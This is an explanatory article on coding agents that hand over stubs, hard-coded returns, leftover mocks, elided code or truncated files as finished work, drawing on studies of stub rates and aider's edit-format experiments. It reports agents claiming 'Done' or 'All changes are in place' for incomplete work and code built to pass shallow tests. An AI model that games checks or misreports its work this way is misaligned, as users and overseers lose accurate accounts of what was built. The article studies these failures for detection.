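# Placeholder stubs, elided code and partial outputs presented as finished work

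## The kinds of unfinished output and when they count as a failure

Coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to write and change software for people, sometimes hand over work with parts missing. A function may have a name but do nothing, a constant may stand in for a figure the program should compute, a comment reading "rest unchanged" may replace two hundred lines of code, or a file may break off mid-statement. If the agent presents such work as complete, the recipient may merge it, ship it or build more software on it. Human programmers also leave functions empty, often for good reasons, so a gap in the code is not necessarily a failure. Whether it is one depends on what the user asked for, when the agent delivered the work and what it told the recipient.

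### From request to work report

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It cannot open a file or start a program. The software around it, called the harness, runs its commands, applies its edits and decides when a session ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list a directory. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A turn can include hundreds of these calls, and it ends when the model writes a message without making another call.

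To change a file, the model must write the change in an edit format. It may write out the whole file again, give a search-and-replace block (the old lines, then the new ones), or produce a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add. Each response also has an output limit, the maximum number of tokens it can contain.

The agent's closing message usually serves as the work report, its own account of what it did. Bolin's example is a one-line note saying that the agent has added the file the user wanted. He points out that the main output is often the code on the user's machine, and that the message marks the end of the loop. Nothing in the cycle he describes compares the message with the files, so that check is left to whoever or whatever judges the work next, which may be a person, a set of tests, or a model grader (a language model that scores or approves another model's work). Some of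 the tests may be hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works.

### One function, five gaps

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent for a function `refund(order_id, amount)`. It must check that the order's balance covers the refund, call the payment provider (the outside company that moves the money) and record the result. In the programming language Python, a working version might look like this:

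```python
def refund(order_id, amount):
    order = db.get_order(order_id)
    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.balance:
        raise RefundError("amount not refundable")
    receipt = payments.refund(order.charge_id, amount)
    db.record_refund(order_id, amount, receipt.id)
    return {"status": "ok", "refund_id": receipt.id}
```

The plainest defective version has no content at all:

```python
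def refund(order_id, amount):
    # TODO: implement refund logic
    pass
```

The word `pass` tells Python to do nothing, so this function is a stub, meaning a function or module that has the right name and signature (the list of inputs it accepts) but lacks the logic that the request called for. The line above `pass` is a placeholder comment, a remark such as "TODO" or "in a real implementation" in place of working code. Because the signature is right, the rest of the shop's software can call the function without an error, but the customer gets no money. In *RealBench*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked models to write whole code repositories from written requirements and design diagrams. One result was a navigation class whose methods for finding a direction, moving and detecting arrival all consisted of `pass`. The six models they ran came out between May 2024 and May 2025, so this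 example comes from an earlier generation.

A second version gives the caller an answer:

```python
def refund(order_id, amount):
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

The dictionary in the last line is hard-coded, meaning a fixed result stands where a computation should be. The function is still a stub, and a worse one, because every caller now receives confirmation of a refund that never happened. A test that checks only for the status "ok" will pass. Special-casing is similar, but the code handles only the inputs that appear in the tests, such as one particular order number. Hidden tests with different orders can expose it. Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. An engineer or a tool deliberately breaks working code, for example by deleting the balance check, and checks whether any test fails. If none does, the same tests would also accept a refund function that never had a balance check.

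In the third version the body of `refund` is identical to the working one. The gap is elsewhere in the program:

```python
class MockPayments:
    def refund(self, charge_id, amount):
        return Receipt(id="mock-123")

payments = MockPayments()
```

A mock stands in for a real dependency (an outside component that the code relies on), has canned behaviour, and normally belongs only in tests. If this one is left in the shipped program, the shop records refunds, with receipt numbers, for money it never returned. Simple detectors miss this form. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) automatically sorts function bodies into five classes and counts three of them as stubs: empty bodies, bodies that only print, declare or return a constant, and bodies with placeholder wording. By that count, more than a quarter of the functions from its small models (3 billion parameters or fewer)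 were stubs. But it puts any body with a branch into its "logic" class, so it would not count the mocked `refund`, which has a branch, as a stub.

Software testers also use "stub" to mean the canned response that a mock gives, and returning a canned response does not make such a stub unfinished. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of machine-written tests, counts "stubbing errors" in this sense, meaning mocks configured with the wrong response.

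The fourth gap appears when `refund` is one method of a larger class and the agent rewrites the file. The new method is complete, but it is followed by the line `# ... rest of class unchanged ...`. This is elision, which means leaving out existing or required content and marking the gap with words. In a chat window the line is harmless because a human reader understands it as shorthand. Search-and-replace blocks and diffs exist so that the model doesn't have to repeat unchanged code. But a harness that treats the text as a full rewrite will save it to disk as is, deleting the existing methods for placing and cancelling orders.

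Truncation, the last of the five, is output that stops before its end because the model reached a token limit. The file might finish with

```python
    receipt = payments.refund(order.charge_id, amo
```

If output is cut off in a way that leaves a syntax error, Python will refuse to load the file, so someone will probably notice. If the cut falls between two functions, the file is still valid, and the missing function causes an error only when something calls it. A prose document that is cut off may produce no error at all.

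All five differ from an ordinary bug, where the logic is present and wrong, though the line is not always sharp. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked a single agent for a program for making retro video games, with a playable test mode. The result looked right when he opened it, and the characters appeared on the screen, but nothing responded to the controls. He traced the fault to a broken connection between the character definitions and the part that runs the game, with no sign of it in the interface. The agent may have written the connection badly or never written it at all. The difference matters little to someone who wanted to play, so it makes sense to treat a required behaviour that is wholly absent as missing content.

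### Three conditions

Unfinished output counts as this kind of failure only when required content is missing, the agent delivers the work as final, and the agent does not disclose the gap where the recipient will see it.

What is required depends on the request and what it plainly implies. The shop owner's three steps are required, but refunds in foreign currencies are required only if the owner mentioned them. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents cope with incomplete client requirements, has a similar rule in its prompt. Where the client left a detail open, the agent should choose something reasonable and should not invent further mandatory rules. The prompt also includes a warning that passing the public checks does not prove the requirements complete. An agent can also produce the required content but fail to put it where the user needs it. In *Characterizing and Detecting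 Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong shared repository and reported "Done". The pull request (a proposal to merge changes) that the user wanted updated had received nothing.

The second condition exempts work in progress. An agent may write ten empty functions, check that the program starts and then fill them in. The state of the files matters only when the agent hands them over as done. In a more elaborate harness that Anthropic's engineer built for the same game-making task, one agent wrote the code in stages and a second judged it, and the two agreed before each stage on what "done" would mean. The stage covering the level editor had 27 criteria. A feature planned for another stage does not count as missing at the end of the current one, but it does if the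 whole run ends without it.

Disclosure is the hardest of the three to judge. *SWE-Clar* requires the agent to "honestly identify anything unfinished" before delivery, but does not specify where. Yang and colleagues argue that developers who delegate long tasks rarely follow each step, and that the work report often becomes their main account of what happened. If the agent reports that refunds work, a TODO in one of thirty changed files does not inform them, even though they could find it. A clear comment may well be enough for someone who reviews a ten-line change line by line. If another agent will continue the task in a new session, the gap belongs in the progress notes it will read. An explicit error helps only partly. A `refund` that raises `NotImplementedError` fails on the first call, so it cannot pass for a working one for long, but a customer may make that call.

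Several ordinary programming habits produce code that looks like a gap and fails one of these conditions.

| Case | Why it is acceptable | What would make it a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed scaffold: `refund` and its neighbours contain only `pass` | The user asked for a skeleton, so nothing required is missing | The user asked for working functions |
| Abstract method: `refund` on a general `PaymentProvider` class raises an error | The logic belongs in the specific classes, one for each provider | The shop needs a specific class and the agent never wrote it |
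| Type stub: a file listing `refund` with its input and output types and no body | Such files hold signatures for checking tools; the logic sits in the ordinary file | The ordinary file is empty too |
| Mock in a unit test | The test concerns the balance check and should not move real money | The shipped program uses the mock |
| Draft labelled as partial: `refund` does not yet record its result | The report names the missing step | The agent delivers the same draft under the heading "complete" |

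*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) points out that success with a mock guarantees success in use only if the mock matches the real implementation. Even a legitimate mock, like the one in the unit-test row, can therefore leave open whether `refund` works with the actual provider, and a report that it does claims more than the test shows.

### The artifact and the report

The files an agent leaves behind (the artifact) and its report on them can each be defective without the other. Yang and colleagues treat a report as a set of checkable claims, and they call reporting unfaithful when it contains false or unsupported claims about the agent's own actions and results. They note that an unfinished task can have an accurate report. Finished work can also have an inaccurate one. In one of their cases, an agent created four new to-do files but reported that the number of pending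 items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. In another case, both the work and the report were defective. The agent was asked to put a drop-down list of domains on a web page. It changed one form, ran a successful build and announced "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had plain text boxes.

Only the second of these meets all three conditions. A false count is a fault and can mislead someone, but no required content is missing. A stub that is reported honestly gives the user less than they asked for, but lets them decide what to do about it. For the refund function, the report could be one sentence: "The balance check and the recording step work, but the payment provider is still a mock, so no money moves."

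*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also separates faulty implementation from inaccurate self-reporting. The researchers searched 20,574 logged sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done, and they could apply either label or both to each episode. The two problems occur in the same session about 1.2 times as often as chance would predict, so they are only loosely connected. This method only catches faults that a developer complained about in the conversation. The three conditions don't require a complaint, so a mocked payment provider that nobody has noticed still meets them. Yang and colleagues came closer to that standard by checking the claims in a separate sample of 435 reports against the session records, whether or not anyone had objected. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports.

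Neither the conditions nor Yang and colleagues' definition mentions intent. Their annotators checked whether the records contradicted a claim, or whether the claim went beyond what the records could support. Intent also makes no difference to the shop's customers, who go without their refunds either way. A file cut short by a token limit therefore falls in the same category as a deliberate attempt to fool a grader, although the two call for different remedies. The cause is worth finding where possible, but the logs often do not reveal it. About 48% of the causes that Tang and colleagues assigned to inaccurate self-reports were "cannot determine", and a definition that required intent would leave many of those cases undecided.

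## Stub functions in generated code and how often they appear

Finding stubs by hand among thousands of functions takes too long, so researchers who count them write a program that splits the source code into functions and applies fixed rules to the statements in each body. The table shows versions of the shop's `refund` function sorted into the five classes that Mahmud and colleagues used for generated C++ code.

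| Class | What the body contains | Version of `refund` | Stub? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No statement | Name and inputs only | Yes |
| Output or trivial only | Printing, a constant return or bare declarations | `return {"status": "ok"}` | Yes |
| Placeholder | Wording such as "in a real implementation", "simulate" or "TODO" | A note that a real version would call the payment provider | Yes |
| Minimal | A few statements, with no branch or loop | Builds a receipt number from the order number and returns it | No |
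| Logic | A branch, a loop or at least three non-trivial statements | The working version, and the one that calls a mock | No |

The version with a TODO comment above `pass` could land in the empty class or the placeholder class, depending on whether the program looks for wording before it discards comments. It counts as a stub either way. So does the bare `return {"status": "ok"}`. A fixed return gets past the rules only when it has a little plausible code around it:

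```python
def refund(order_id, amount):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise RefundError("amount not refundable")
    return {"status": "ok", "refund_id": "rf_20418"}
```

This function rejects a zero or negative amount. For any other amount, it confirms a refund without issuing one and gives an invented receipt number. The rules put the function in the logic class because its `if` is a branch. They are based on the structure of a function's body and do not test whether the returned value depends on the work the caller asked for.

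The rules also count some finished functions as stubs. For example, a function that only needs to return the shop's currency code is complete in one line, but the rules put it in the trivial class. To measure how often the program was wrong, two annotators labelled 100 functions, twenty from each class, without seeing the program's labels. The program had marked 60 of them as stubs, while the annotators marked 43 and 57. The first annotator agreed with 65% of the program's stub labels, and the second agreed with 82%. The program found 91% of the stubs marked by the first annotator and 86% of those marked by the second. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the program over-counts stubs. Because the sample had equal numbers from each class and the full set did not, these percentages can't be used directly to correct the overall stub rate.

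A rule that checks function bodies also misses functions that are absent, as when an elision deletes existing methods. The C++ study could partly get around this because each model first listed the functions it would write. When the researchers later compared rounds of repair, they counted a planned function as a stub if it never appeared in the code.

### The rate in small models

Mahmud and colleagues tested four open code models that run on a laptop: Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and OpenCoder and DeepCoder with 1.5 billion each. The tasks came from all 166 requirement sections of eleven public requirements documents, including those for an Indian police case-management system, the KeePass password manager and a small game. For each section, the model planned up to five functions and then wrote them one at a time, giving three to six steps of reasoning before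 the code. The researchers ran every section under two prompts, one with only the instruction "Write C++ code" and the other with instructions to write secure, robust and defensive code with input validation.

The models wrote 5,145 functions. Under the general prompt 27.8% of them were stubs, and under the secure prompt 28.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the stubs had empty bodies, which made up 18.2% of all functions. OpenCoder had the highest rate, 40.9% under the general prompt and 49.2% under the secure one. The larger Qwen model left fewer bodies empty, but its share of functions with placeholder wording rose from 4.8% under the general prompt to 9.9% under the secure prompt.

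The reasoning did not predict which functions were stubs. Under the secure prompt, 20.1% of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check were stubs. In one example, the smaller Qwen model had to validate a website's HTML. It wrote four steps for parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries that could do this, but the function body contained only comments and `return true`.

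The researchers called the code for a section usable if it compiled and no planned function was a stub. They ran no tests, so usable code could still be wrong. The best model, the larger Qwen, produced usable code for 13.9% of sections under the general prompt and 12.7% under the secure one. No other model exceeded 6.6%, and DeepCoder produced no usable sections under the secure prompt.

The researchers ran two rounds of repair on the two Qwen models and OpenCoder, giving them compiler errors and asking them to fill in missing function bodies. Under the general prompt, the share of planned functions that were stubs or missing fell from 28.1% to 16.5%. More than 80% of sections remained unusable. For OpenCoder, the number of sections that compiled fell from 33 to 24, because a newly written function could break a file that had compiled while the function was empty. Empty functions rarely cause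 compiler errors, so a project that checks only whether code compiles will tend to favour stubs.

These are very small models, and unlike coding agents, they could not run their code or look through an existing project. The researchers also ran each prompt only once per section. The rate of roughly 28% therefore describes small local models that write C++ straight from requirements, and is not an estimate for Codex, Claude Code or other agents that use frontier models (the most capable models available). Mahmud and colleagues suspect that their models left stubs partly because the requirements did not specify the data structures that the functions needed, but they did not test this.

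### Small commercial models inside coding agents

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) tested three newer, cheaper models from large developers in real coding agents. They ran Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Cursor, and also ran Haiku in Claude Code. The models had to write one Java method for each of 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that each have a single numeric answer. The prompt told them not to put known answers directly into the code.

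Their program traces the value each method returns back through the code to see whether any computation produced it, without looking at the method's shape. Of the 7,593 methods, 38.4% did not compute the value they returned. Some returned a hard-coded number, some returned a sentence where a number belonged, and some never set an answer.

The rate of stubs varied widely with the set-up. One version of the prompt asked for a hundred solutions in each Java class, and the other for a separate class for each problem.

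| Model and tool | No real computation, 100 problems per class | No real computation, one class per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini in Cursor | 87.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemini Flash 3 in Cursor | 59.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Cursor | 28.6% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 18.9% | 16.4% |

Haiku did worse in Cursor than in Claude Code under one prompt and better under the other. A stub rate for Haiku would therefore mean little unless the tool and prompt were also given. Adikari and Herath ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

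In the worst case in the table, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a helper that multiplies the problem's number by 97, adds 13 and scrambles the result in a loop, without ever using the problem itself. In that run, 792 methods got their answers from the helper, all different and all wrong. Both ways of counting would miss it if they looked only at the computation. The rules for the C++ study would put it in the logic class because it has a loop, and a search for typed-in numbers would find nothing because arithmetic produces the value. The helper was detectable because it ran about a thousand times faster than any genuine attempt and was never right.

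Several features of the experiment push the rate up. The prompt told the models to put in their first output without validating it, so they did not run and fix their code as usual. Many of the later puzzles are very hard, and the prompt did not include an option to say that a puzzle couldn't be solved. Adikari and Herath say that we can't draw conclusions about frontier models from their results, and that the models might have behaved very differently if the prompt had included such an option.

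### Gaps at the scale of a repository

Published studies of whole-repository generation usually describe stubs without counting them. In the RealBench study by Li and colleagues, models wrote code for 61 Python repositories without an agent loop. Its failure analysis describes some generated repositories that had unfinished core modules, or placeholder code that did nothing, where the main business logic belonged. Others had correct module names and attributes but only `pass` in the bodies, like the navigation class described earlier. The paper does not report how common either fault was.

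In one of their cases, the requested feature was missing even though the code contained no stub. The requirements specified a tool to audit the text chunks and metadata in a database, but the model wrote only functions for creating, deleting and cleaning up collections of data.

The RealBench scores do not measure how often models write stubs. The best average completion rate, the share of required classes, functions and methods that the model generated, was 91.18%, while the best average test pass rate was 19.39%. Most of that gap could come from code that is present but wrong as easily as from stubs. The most common error in the test logs, at 54.3%, was a failed assertion, meaning that a result differed from the expected one. One function in the study did its work but ended without a `return` statement, so it returned `None` where the test expected 2. A method containing only `pass` also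 returns `None` and fails in the same way.

Agents that translate existing programs into another language leave out features on a larger scale. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) covers 84 such runs, with four agents and 21 programs. For taskwarrior, a to-do list program with more than 52 required commands, agents typically implemented 10 to 12. For the calculator qalculate, no agent implemented more than basic arithmetic. The Codex agent's version of prettier, which reformats source code, returned its input unchanged and passed none of the tests. A function that returns its input is neither empty nor constant, so the five-class rules would probably classify it as minimal. A program that inspects function bodies will not find the forty or so missing taskwarrior commands if the agent never wrote functions for them.

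### What is known about frontier agents

No study from 2026 appears to have sorted the function bodies written by frontier agents into classes like these, so their stub rate is unknown. The closest figures come from researchers who read failed runs and recorded why each failed.

The most recent figures are in *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of 171 tasks that each require matching changes in two or more repositories. The best of the five models tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.48% of the tasks. The researchers assigned one main cause to each failed run they analysed. They used "incomplete implementation" for runs where the agent had not implemented all the required functionality. This was the main cause in 29.4% of the failures for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 25.4% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 25.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The most common cause for all three models was a mismatch between the repositories.

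A failure in the incomplete category may not contain a stub, because an agent that overlooks a requirement may write no code for it at all. Some stubs may also appear in runs from other categories, since each run has only one label. But the figures show that missing functionality was still a common reason for failure in autumn 2026, including with a strong commercial model.

An earlier analysis gives a somewhat lower figure for an older model. *Toward Executable Repository-Level Code Generation via Environment Alignment* (2026) describes a system that generates repositories and then repairs their dependencies. Of the failures that remained after repair with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 18.18% were mainly due to missing, unfinished or partly implemented code, and 39.39% to wrong logic. The repairs had already removed some failures, so the mix in unrepaired output may differ.

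*ProgramBench* (2026) gave each of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, 200 working programs without their source code and asked it to write software that behaved the same way. In the May 2026 results, no model passed all the tests for any task. Yet in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agent submitted its program voluntarily rather than running out of time or steps. In nearly every run, an agent therefore submitted a program with at least one fault when it could have continued working. The tests do not show how many of those faults were missing features, or whether the agents disclosed them.

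Even the better programs had far fewer functions than the originals. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median function count was 39 for Opus 4.7, compared with 133 for the originals, and 9 for GPT 5.4, compared with 88. The lower counts don't by themselves show that content is missing, because the agents wrote longer functions and put them in fewer files. But an agent that chooses its own structure can omit a feature without leaving an empty function behind. In RealBench, the design specified the class and method names, so a model could supply a name and omit the body. A low stub count may therefore reflect the kind of task as much as the completeness of the work.

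### The stubs that developers label

Another possible source is the comments that programmers leave in their own code. Software engineers use the term self-admitted technical debt for shortcomings that developers record in comments, often with a word such as TODO. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript code from November 2022 to July 2025 for comments that credit an AI tool with generating or suggesting something. They found 6,540 different comments, of which 96 also contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX, and 81 remained after they removed false matches.

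Of these, 33 were design problems, such as code in need of restructuring. Another 17 were unfinished implementations, 17 were missing or inadequate tests, 11 were known bugs and 3 were documentation problems. One of the unfinished cases is a function that a developer had marked as created by Gemini. Its body only prints "TODO implement me", and the whole function is commented out.

The AI tool was blamed for the gap in only six of the 17 unfinished cases. In nine others, the developer said AI helped them deal with debt, for instance by suggesting an improvement to existing code. The total of six in nearly three years undercounts the stubs that AI tools left in public code. A comment had to name an AI tool and use one of four keywords, so "in a real implementation, this would call the payment provider" would not qualify. Someone also had to notice the gap, or leave in place a marker the tool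 had written, and identical comments counted only once.

Most stubs are not labeled. Empty bodies were the largest group in the C++ study, and Adikari and Herath found a TODO marker in only 3 of their 7,593 methods. Of the 2,913 methods that did not compute their answer, 2,549 had no comment about it, and 18 had a comment claiming that the value was computed.

Much larger surveys of AI-written code do not fill this gap, because they measure other things. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran automatic code checkers on 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that carried explicit signs of AI authorship. It sorted the 484,366 issues it found into poor style or structure, incorrect behaviour and security risks. There is no category for a function that lacks the logic it was supposed to contain, so a `refund` function that always returns "ok" could go uncounted.

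## How editing formats lead models to leave out code

When a model replaces working code with a comment such as "rest unchanged", the edit format determines whether that code is lost. The comment restores nothing by itself, so some part of the harness has to detect it and put the missing lines back. Output limits and elided examples in training data both encourage this shorthand. The edit format also encourages it, because it determines how much unchanged code the model has to repeat.

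Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff turns the old code C and the finished code C′ into a written edit. Patch applies that edit to the old code, and it must give back the finished code exactly:

Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

In a coding agent, the model writes the edit and the harness runs Patch. The model can safely leave out lines that Patch can recover from C. If Patch can't recover them, the equation doesn't hold and the saved file is missing those lines.

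Suppose the shop's `refund` function is in a file of 1,000 lines of about 10 tokens each, and the owner asks for a change that replaces 40 consecutive lines. The table estimates how many tokens the edit would take in each of four formats.

| Format | What the model writes | Output tokens | Effect of a "rest unchanged" marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | All 1,000 lines | 10,000 | Deletes the 960 lines it stands for |
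| Search-and-replace block | 40 old lines, 40 new ones | 800 | In the old text, the edit fails; in the new text, it deletes the matched lines it stands for |
| Unified diff | 40 deleted lines, 40 added ones, 6 lines of context | 860 | Depends on the kind of line that holds it |
| Sketch for a second model | 40 new lines, a few markers and landmarks | about 450 | Tells the second model to keep the existing lines |

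The rewrite takes 12.5 times as many tokens as the replace block. The difference shrinks as the change grows, because a replace block contains both the old and the new text, and at 500 changed lines the two formats take the same number of tokens. Scattered changes also take many tokens. Forty single-line changes in different places, each with three lines of context on either side to locate it, take 5,600 tokens as replace blocks and 3,200 as diffs.

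### Full rewrites

Claude Code's Write tool can replace the contents of an existing file with the model's text, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Google's *File system tools reference* describes the same ability in the `write_file` tool of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The advantage of this format is that the edit can't miss its target, because nothing in the text has to match the old file.

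The model can save most of the tokens in a full rewrite by writing only the 40 new lines and a single marker. This takes about 410 tokens, roughly half as many as the replace block, which makes it the shortest output of all. It also deletes 960 lines and leaves a file of 41, because in this format the harness correctly treats whatever the model writes as the new file. If the shop keeps its code under version control, the owner can recover the lines once somebody notices.

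### Search-and-replace blocks

Claude Code's Edit tool replaces an old string with a new one if three checks pass. The model must have read the file in the current conversation, although newer models can skip this in some cases. The old string must match the file's text exactly, including whitespace. It must also appear only once, unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. Gemini CLI's `replace` tool also expects a single literal match by default.

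These checks catch an elision in the old string, because the file contains no line reading "rest unchanged". The edit fails, the model gets an error, and the file stays as it was. An elision in the new string gets through. Suppose the owner wants a log entry for every refund request. The model copies the whole seven-line `refund` function correctly as the old string and gives this as the new one:

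```python
def refund(order_id, amount):
    log.info("refund requested for %s", order_id)
    # ... rest of function unchanged ...
```

The old text matches once, so the harness replaces seven lines with three. Python loads the file without an error, but `refund` is now a stub that logs the request, returns nothing and moves no money. The edit can't change anything outside the matched text, so the other 993 lines are safe.

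### Unified diffs

A unified diff marks each line with its first character: a space for context, a minus sign for a deletion, a plus sign for an addition. The log entry needs only one added line:

```diff
@@ ... @@
 def refund(order_id, amount):
+    log.info("refund requested for %s", order_id)
     order = db.get_order(order_id)
```

The line that starts with `@@` opens a hunk, which is one block of changes. This line normally holds line numbers that the patching program uses to find where to apply the hunk.

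In a diff, a "rest unchanged" marker on a context or deletion line will match nothing in the file, and a strict patching program will reject the hunk. On an added line, the marker leaves a stray comment in the code, but the existing lines survive because a diff deletes only the lines that the model has written out with a minus sign, whereas a replace block deletes any line of the old text that the model does not repeat. A diff loses this protection if the model writes the whole old function as deletions and a new version as additions. An elision in the new version then does the same damage as in the `refund` example above.

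### Sketches merged by a second model

In a sketch, the model writes the changed parts and puts a line such as "... existing code ..." wherever the file should stay as it is. A second model, usually smaller and cheaper, then merges the sketch into the old file. Of the four formats, this is the only one in which the marker is a valid instruction.

The merge can still go wrong. If the second model writes out the merged file in full, it has to generate the 10,000 tokens that the first model avoided, and any code it leaves out is deleted. The marker can also be ambiguous. A line such as "... validation logic ..." may refer to checks in the old file or to checks that nobody has written yet. If they are unwritten, the second model has to invent them, drop the line or copy it into the program as a placeholder comment. A sketch that is correct in one harness will also delete most of a file in a harness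 that expects a full rewrite.

### Aider's refactoring experiment

In 2023 many programmers complained that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, was "lazy" because it left comments where code should be. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports results from a benchmark that the developer of aider, an AI coding assistant for the terminal, built to provoke and count these omissions. On aider's older benchmark of 133 small Python exercises, GPT-4 Turbo typically left out code in only the two or three exercises with the most code, so the new benchmark needed large files.

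A script searched nine popular open-source Python projects for big methods inside much bigger classes. It kept only methods that didn't use `self`, the variable a method uses to access its object, so that moving one out of its class takes little more than cut and paste. In each of the resulting 89 tasks, the model had to turn a method into a stand-alone function with the same name and update the calls to it.

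The test for each task relies on Python's syntax tree, the structure that Python builds when it reads a program. The tree has a node for every element of the code, such as a call, a comparison or a name, and none for comments. An answer passes if:

1. the changed file is valid Python;
2. the method now exists as a top-level function;
3. that function has about as many nodes as the original method;
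4. the class is still there and has shrunk by about the same number.

Correctly moving a 150-node method out of a 500-node class should produce a function of about 150 nodes and leave about 350 in the class. If the model writes only the function's name, a comment reading "include original method body" and `pass`, the function has too few nodes and fails the test. If it leaves out `pass`, the file isn't valid Python, because a function needs at least one statement. If it elides the rest of the class, the class has too few nodes. Changing `<=` to `<` in the function would go undetected, since the number of nodes stays the same. Aider's developer calls the test a basic sanity check, and notes that its results agree well with another sign of elision, new comments containing "…".

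With aider's existing search-and-replace format, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% and wrote lazy comments in 12 of the 89 tasks. With unified diffs, it scored 61% and wrote them in 4. GPT-4 from June 2023 also improved, from 26% to 59%, although 28% of the files were too long for it to read, which capped its score at 72%.

Changing the prompt did not have the same effect. Programmers were sharing appeals that said the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and suffered from "truncated code trauma". Adding these to the prompt lowered the score with both formats. The developer also tried telling the model to be tireless and diligent, and tried formats based on line numbers and on OpenAI's structured function calls. Unified diffs beat all of these by a wide margin.

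Later versions of GPT-4 Turbo did not fix the problem. OpenAI intended the January 2024 version to be less lazy. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that it did worse than the November model with unified diffs and better with search-and-replace blocks, although both models scored higher with diffs. The ranking of the two models therefore depended on the editing format, just as Claude Haiku's stub rate depended on the tool and prompt. In April 2024, Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* gave the next version 34% and called it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models.

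### Rigour or better patching

Aider's developer suggests that unified diffs make the model write as if a program will read its output. Diffs usually go to `patch`, a rigid tool that can't interpret informal remarks, and the model's training data contains many diffs. But search-and-replace blocks also go to a program, so the explanation holds only if the model associates diffs with strict, complete text more strongly than it does search-and-replace blocks.

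Another possible explanation is that the model wrote similar code in both formats, but aider applied more of it correctly in one of them. The benchmark score can't distinguish between these explanations, because a failed edit leaves the method inside the class and lowers the score just as elided code does.

Most of the improvement in the score probably came from something other than fewer lazy comments, though the write-up doesn't break the failures down by cause. The score rose from 20%, or about 18 of the 89 tasks, to 61%, or about 54, so the new format gained about 36 tasks. Lazy comments disappeared from 8 tasks, and even if all 8 turned into passes, they would explain less than a quarter of the gain. At the baseline, about 71 tasks failed, and at least 59 of them had no lazy comment. Some of those answers may have left code out without a comment, which the node count would include but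 the comment count would not.

Aider's other tests also suggest that patching matters. The prompt for the new format asks for "high level" diffs, which replace whole functions instead of scattered lines. Without that request, edits failed to apply or produced broken code 30–50% more often. Aider also applies diffs leniently. It drops the line numbers, which GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and searches for the old text instead. If that fails, it tries again with adjusted indentation, smaller pieces or less context. On the older set of small exercises, turning this leniency off caused nine times as many editing errors. These tests measured editing errors and did not count elisions, so they can't show why the lazy comments fell from 12 to 4.

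That fall remains the best evidence for the rigour explanation, because the comment count reflects what the model wrote, whether or not the rest of the edit worked. Length doesn't explain the fall, since in either format the model has to write a method out twice to move it, once to delete it and once to add it. But the difference is eight tasks, and the write-up mentions no repeated runs. Aider also changed the instructions when it changed the syntax. A cleaner test would keep the instructions the same and count omissions in the model's output before any patching.

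Later work makes it less likely that diff syntax is better in general. Cheng and colleagues trained a small model to produce the same edits in different styles. For diffs with a few lines of context, the model solved 45.1% of test tasks on average with the plus-and-minus style and 55.9% with search-and-replace blocks. This model was much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo and had special training, so the result doesn't contradict aider's result for GPT-4 Turbo, but it suggests that the better syntax depends on the model.

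Scores can also change a lot when the format stays the same. In *agent*, a change to the code editor Zed, Syvokon rewrote the instructions for the editing tool and loosened the test to accept several correct outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate on that test rose from 0.35 to 0.86. The new instructions and the looser test were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated.

### Diffs that follow the structure of the code

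Cheng and colleagues note that rewrites are slow and expensive, while ordinary diffs make small models less accurate. They fine-tuned three open code models, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, on each format and tested them on short editing and bug-fixing tasks. The table gives the average share of tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder, the 7-billion-parameter model, solved.

| Output format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
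| Full code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff with line numbers | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers also shown in the input | 37.7% |
| Diff that locates the change by its surrounding text | 54.4% |
| Diff that replaces whole blocks, such as a loop or a branch | 56.0% |
| Diff that replaces whole functions | 57.3% |
| Whole functions or full code, whichever is shorter | 58.0% |

The diffs with line numbers almost always applied, because the patching program edited the stated lines without checking their contents. It often changed the wrong lines, and an automatic code checker found heavy damage in the results. When a format rejects a bad edit, the agent at least learns that something is wrong.

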